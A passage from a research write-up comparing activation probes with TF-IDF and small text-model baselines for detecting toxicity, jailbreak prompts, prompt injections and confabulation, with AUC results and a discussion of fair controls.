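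| Moderation | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 |

It is fairer to compare TF-IDF with the original probe than with the probe that had no labels. The labels describe the texts, not the models, so anyone who had the labels to train the original probe could also have trained a TF-IDF classifier, which would work alongside any language model without being transferred. The original probe beats TF-IDF by a large margin on sentiment and toxicity and by a small one on moderation, but has no lead on jailbreaking. The probe without labels also beats TF-IDF on sentiment and toxicity, even though TF-IDF was trained on thousands of labelled texts.

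For the same reason, the results with few labels need careful interpretation. With 25 labelled texts, TF-IDF had an AUC of 0.668 on toxicity, far below the carried-over probe, but that probe had been trained on the full labelled set with a different model. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* explicitly recommends carrying a probe over only when the original training texts have been deleted or are private. If the texts are still available, training a new probe on the second model takes little compute and usually works better.

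Lee and Kondor also tested how much TF-IDF depended on a few words. For each label, they deleted every test text that contained any of the 50 most predictive words. On toxicity, TF-IDF's score fell from 0.904 to 0.751, while the score of the probe carried over to Qwen-2.5-3B rose from 0.951 to 0.969. The test was impossible on jailbreaking because every jailbreaking prompt in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words, so no positive examples were left. This helps explain TF-IDF's high score on jailbreaking.

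This test favours the probe because the deleted texts contain the words most useful to TF-IDF. A second test balanced the vocabulary of positive and negative examples. On toxicity, TF-IDF scored 0.706 and the probe 0.852. On jailbreaking, both lost about 15 points, and TF-IDF still scored higher, at 0.828 to the probe's 0.778. So a probe can use information beyond word counts in one task and show no advantage in another, even with the same models and methods.

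### What a margin over TF-IDF shows

Researchers also use text baselines as controls when studying what a model represents internally. In Kazei's tests of whether a small model will answer a question correctly, make something up (confabulate) or refuse, only the activations' margin over the best baseline counts. One baseline uses both the question's text and a person's judgment of how hard the question should be for the model. This control is demanding because a person can often tell that a question is obscure, so a probe that detects only obscurity should gain little or nothing over the baseline.

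The details of the probe can still affect its lead over the word-count baseline. With 2,048 activations for each of only 784 questions, an ordinary logistic regression could have fitted the training questions by chance. Kazei first reduced the activations to the 16 directions in which they varied most. With 784 questions, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy near 50% is about 3.5 points, so a smaller lead could easily be luck. Kazei also takes the best of several probe scores, which makes a lucky lead more likely unless that choice is made using separate questions.

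Even a large and reliable margin over TF-IDF shows only that the activations contain information about the label that one word-count model did not extract from the text. This information could be word order or which words are synonyms. A pretrained text model can use both without the activations.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* trains detectors on one set of prompt injections and tests them on another. TF-IDF scored 0.59, MiniLM 0.79 and the transferred probe 0.85, so MiniLM, a small text model, closed more than three quarters of the gap between TF-IDF and the probe. On JailbreakBench, however, MiniLM scored no higher than TF-IDF (both 0.76), while the probe scored 0.95. A stronger text model might close that gap too, or the probe might have learned something from its training data that the text models did not.

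Better training data can also close the gap. In *The Entanglement Wall*, TF-IDF models trained on broad data scored close to chance on matched pairs. Text classifiers trained on other matched pairs reached AUCs of 0.865 to 0.955 across four sets of pairs. On the set of 70 pairs, the activations of three language models added nothing measurable to the text classifiers' performance. A researcher who had compared a probe trained on matched pairs with a TF-IDF model trained on broad data would have found a large margin and credited it to the activations.

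A good enough text model should in principle match any probe at detecting harmful prompts, because the label is a property of the prompt and the probed model computes its activations from that same prompt. A probe may still be worth using because it takes less compute than running a second large model or needs fewer labelled examples.

Unlike harmfulness labels, confabulation labels depend on what a particular model has learned. Two models can give different answers to the same question, and a text classifier can't predict both correctly without learning about each model separately. But a probe that beats TF-IDF may not have found anything specific to the model. It may only be better at recognising questions that are hard for nearly every model. A closer control is to train a second probe on a different model's activations for the same questions, with the first model's answers as the labels.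 If the second probe predicts the first model's mistakes equally well, the original probe may have detected only that the questions were hard.
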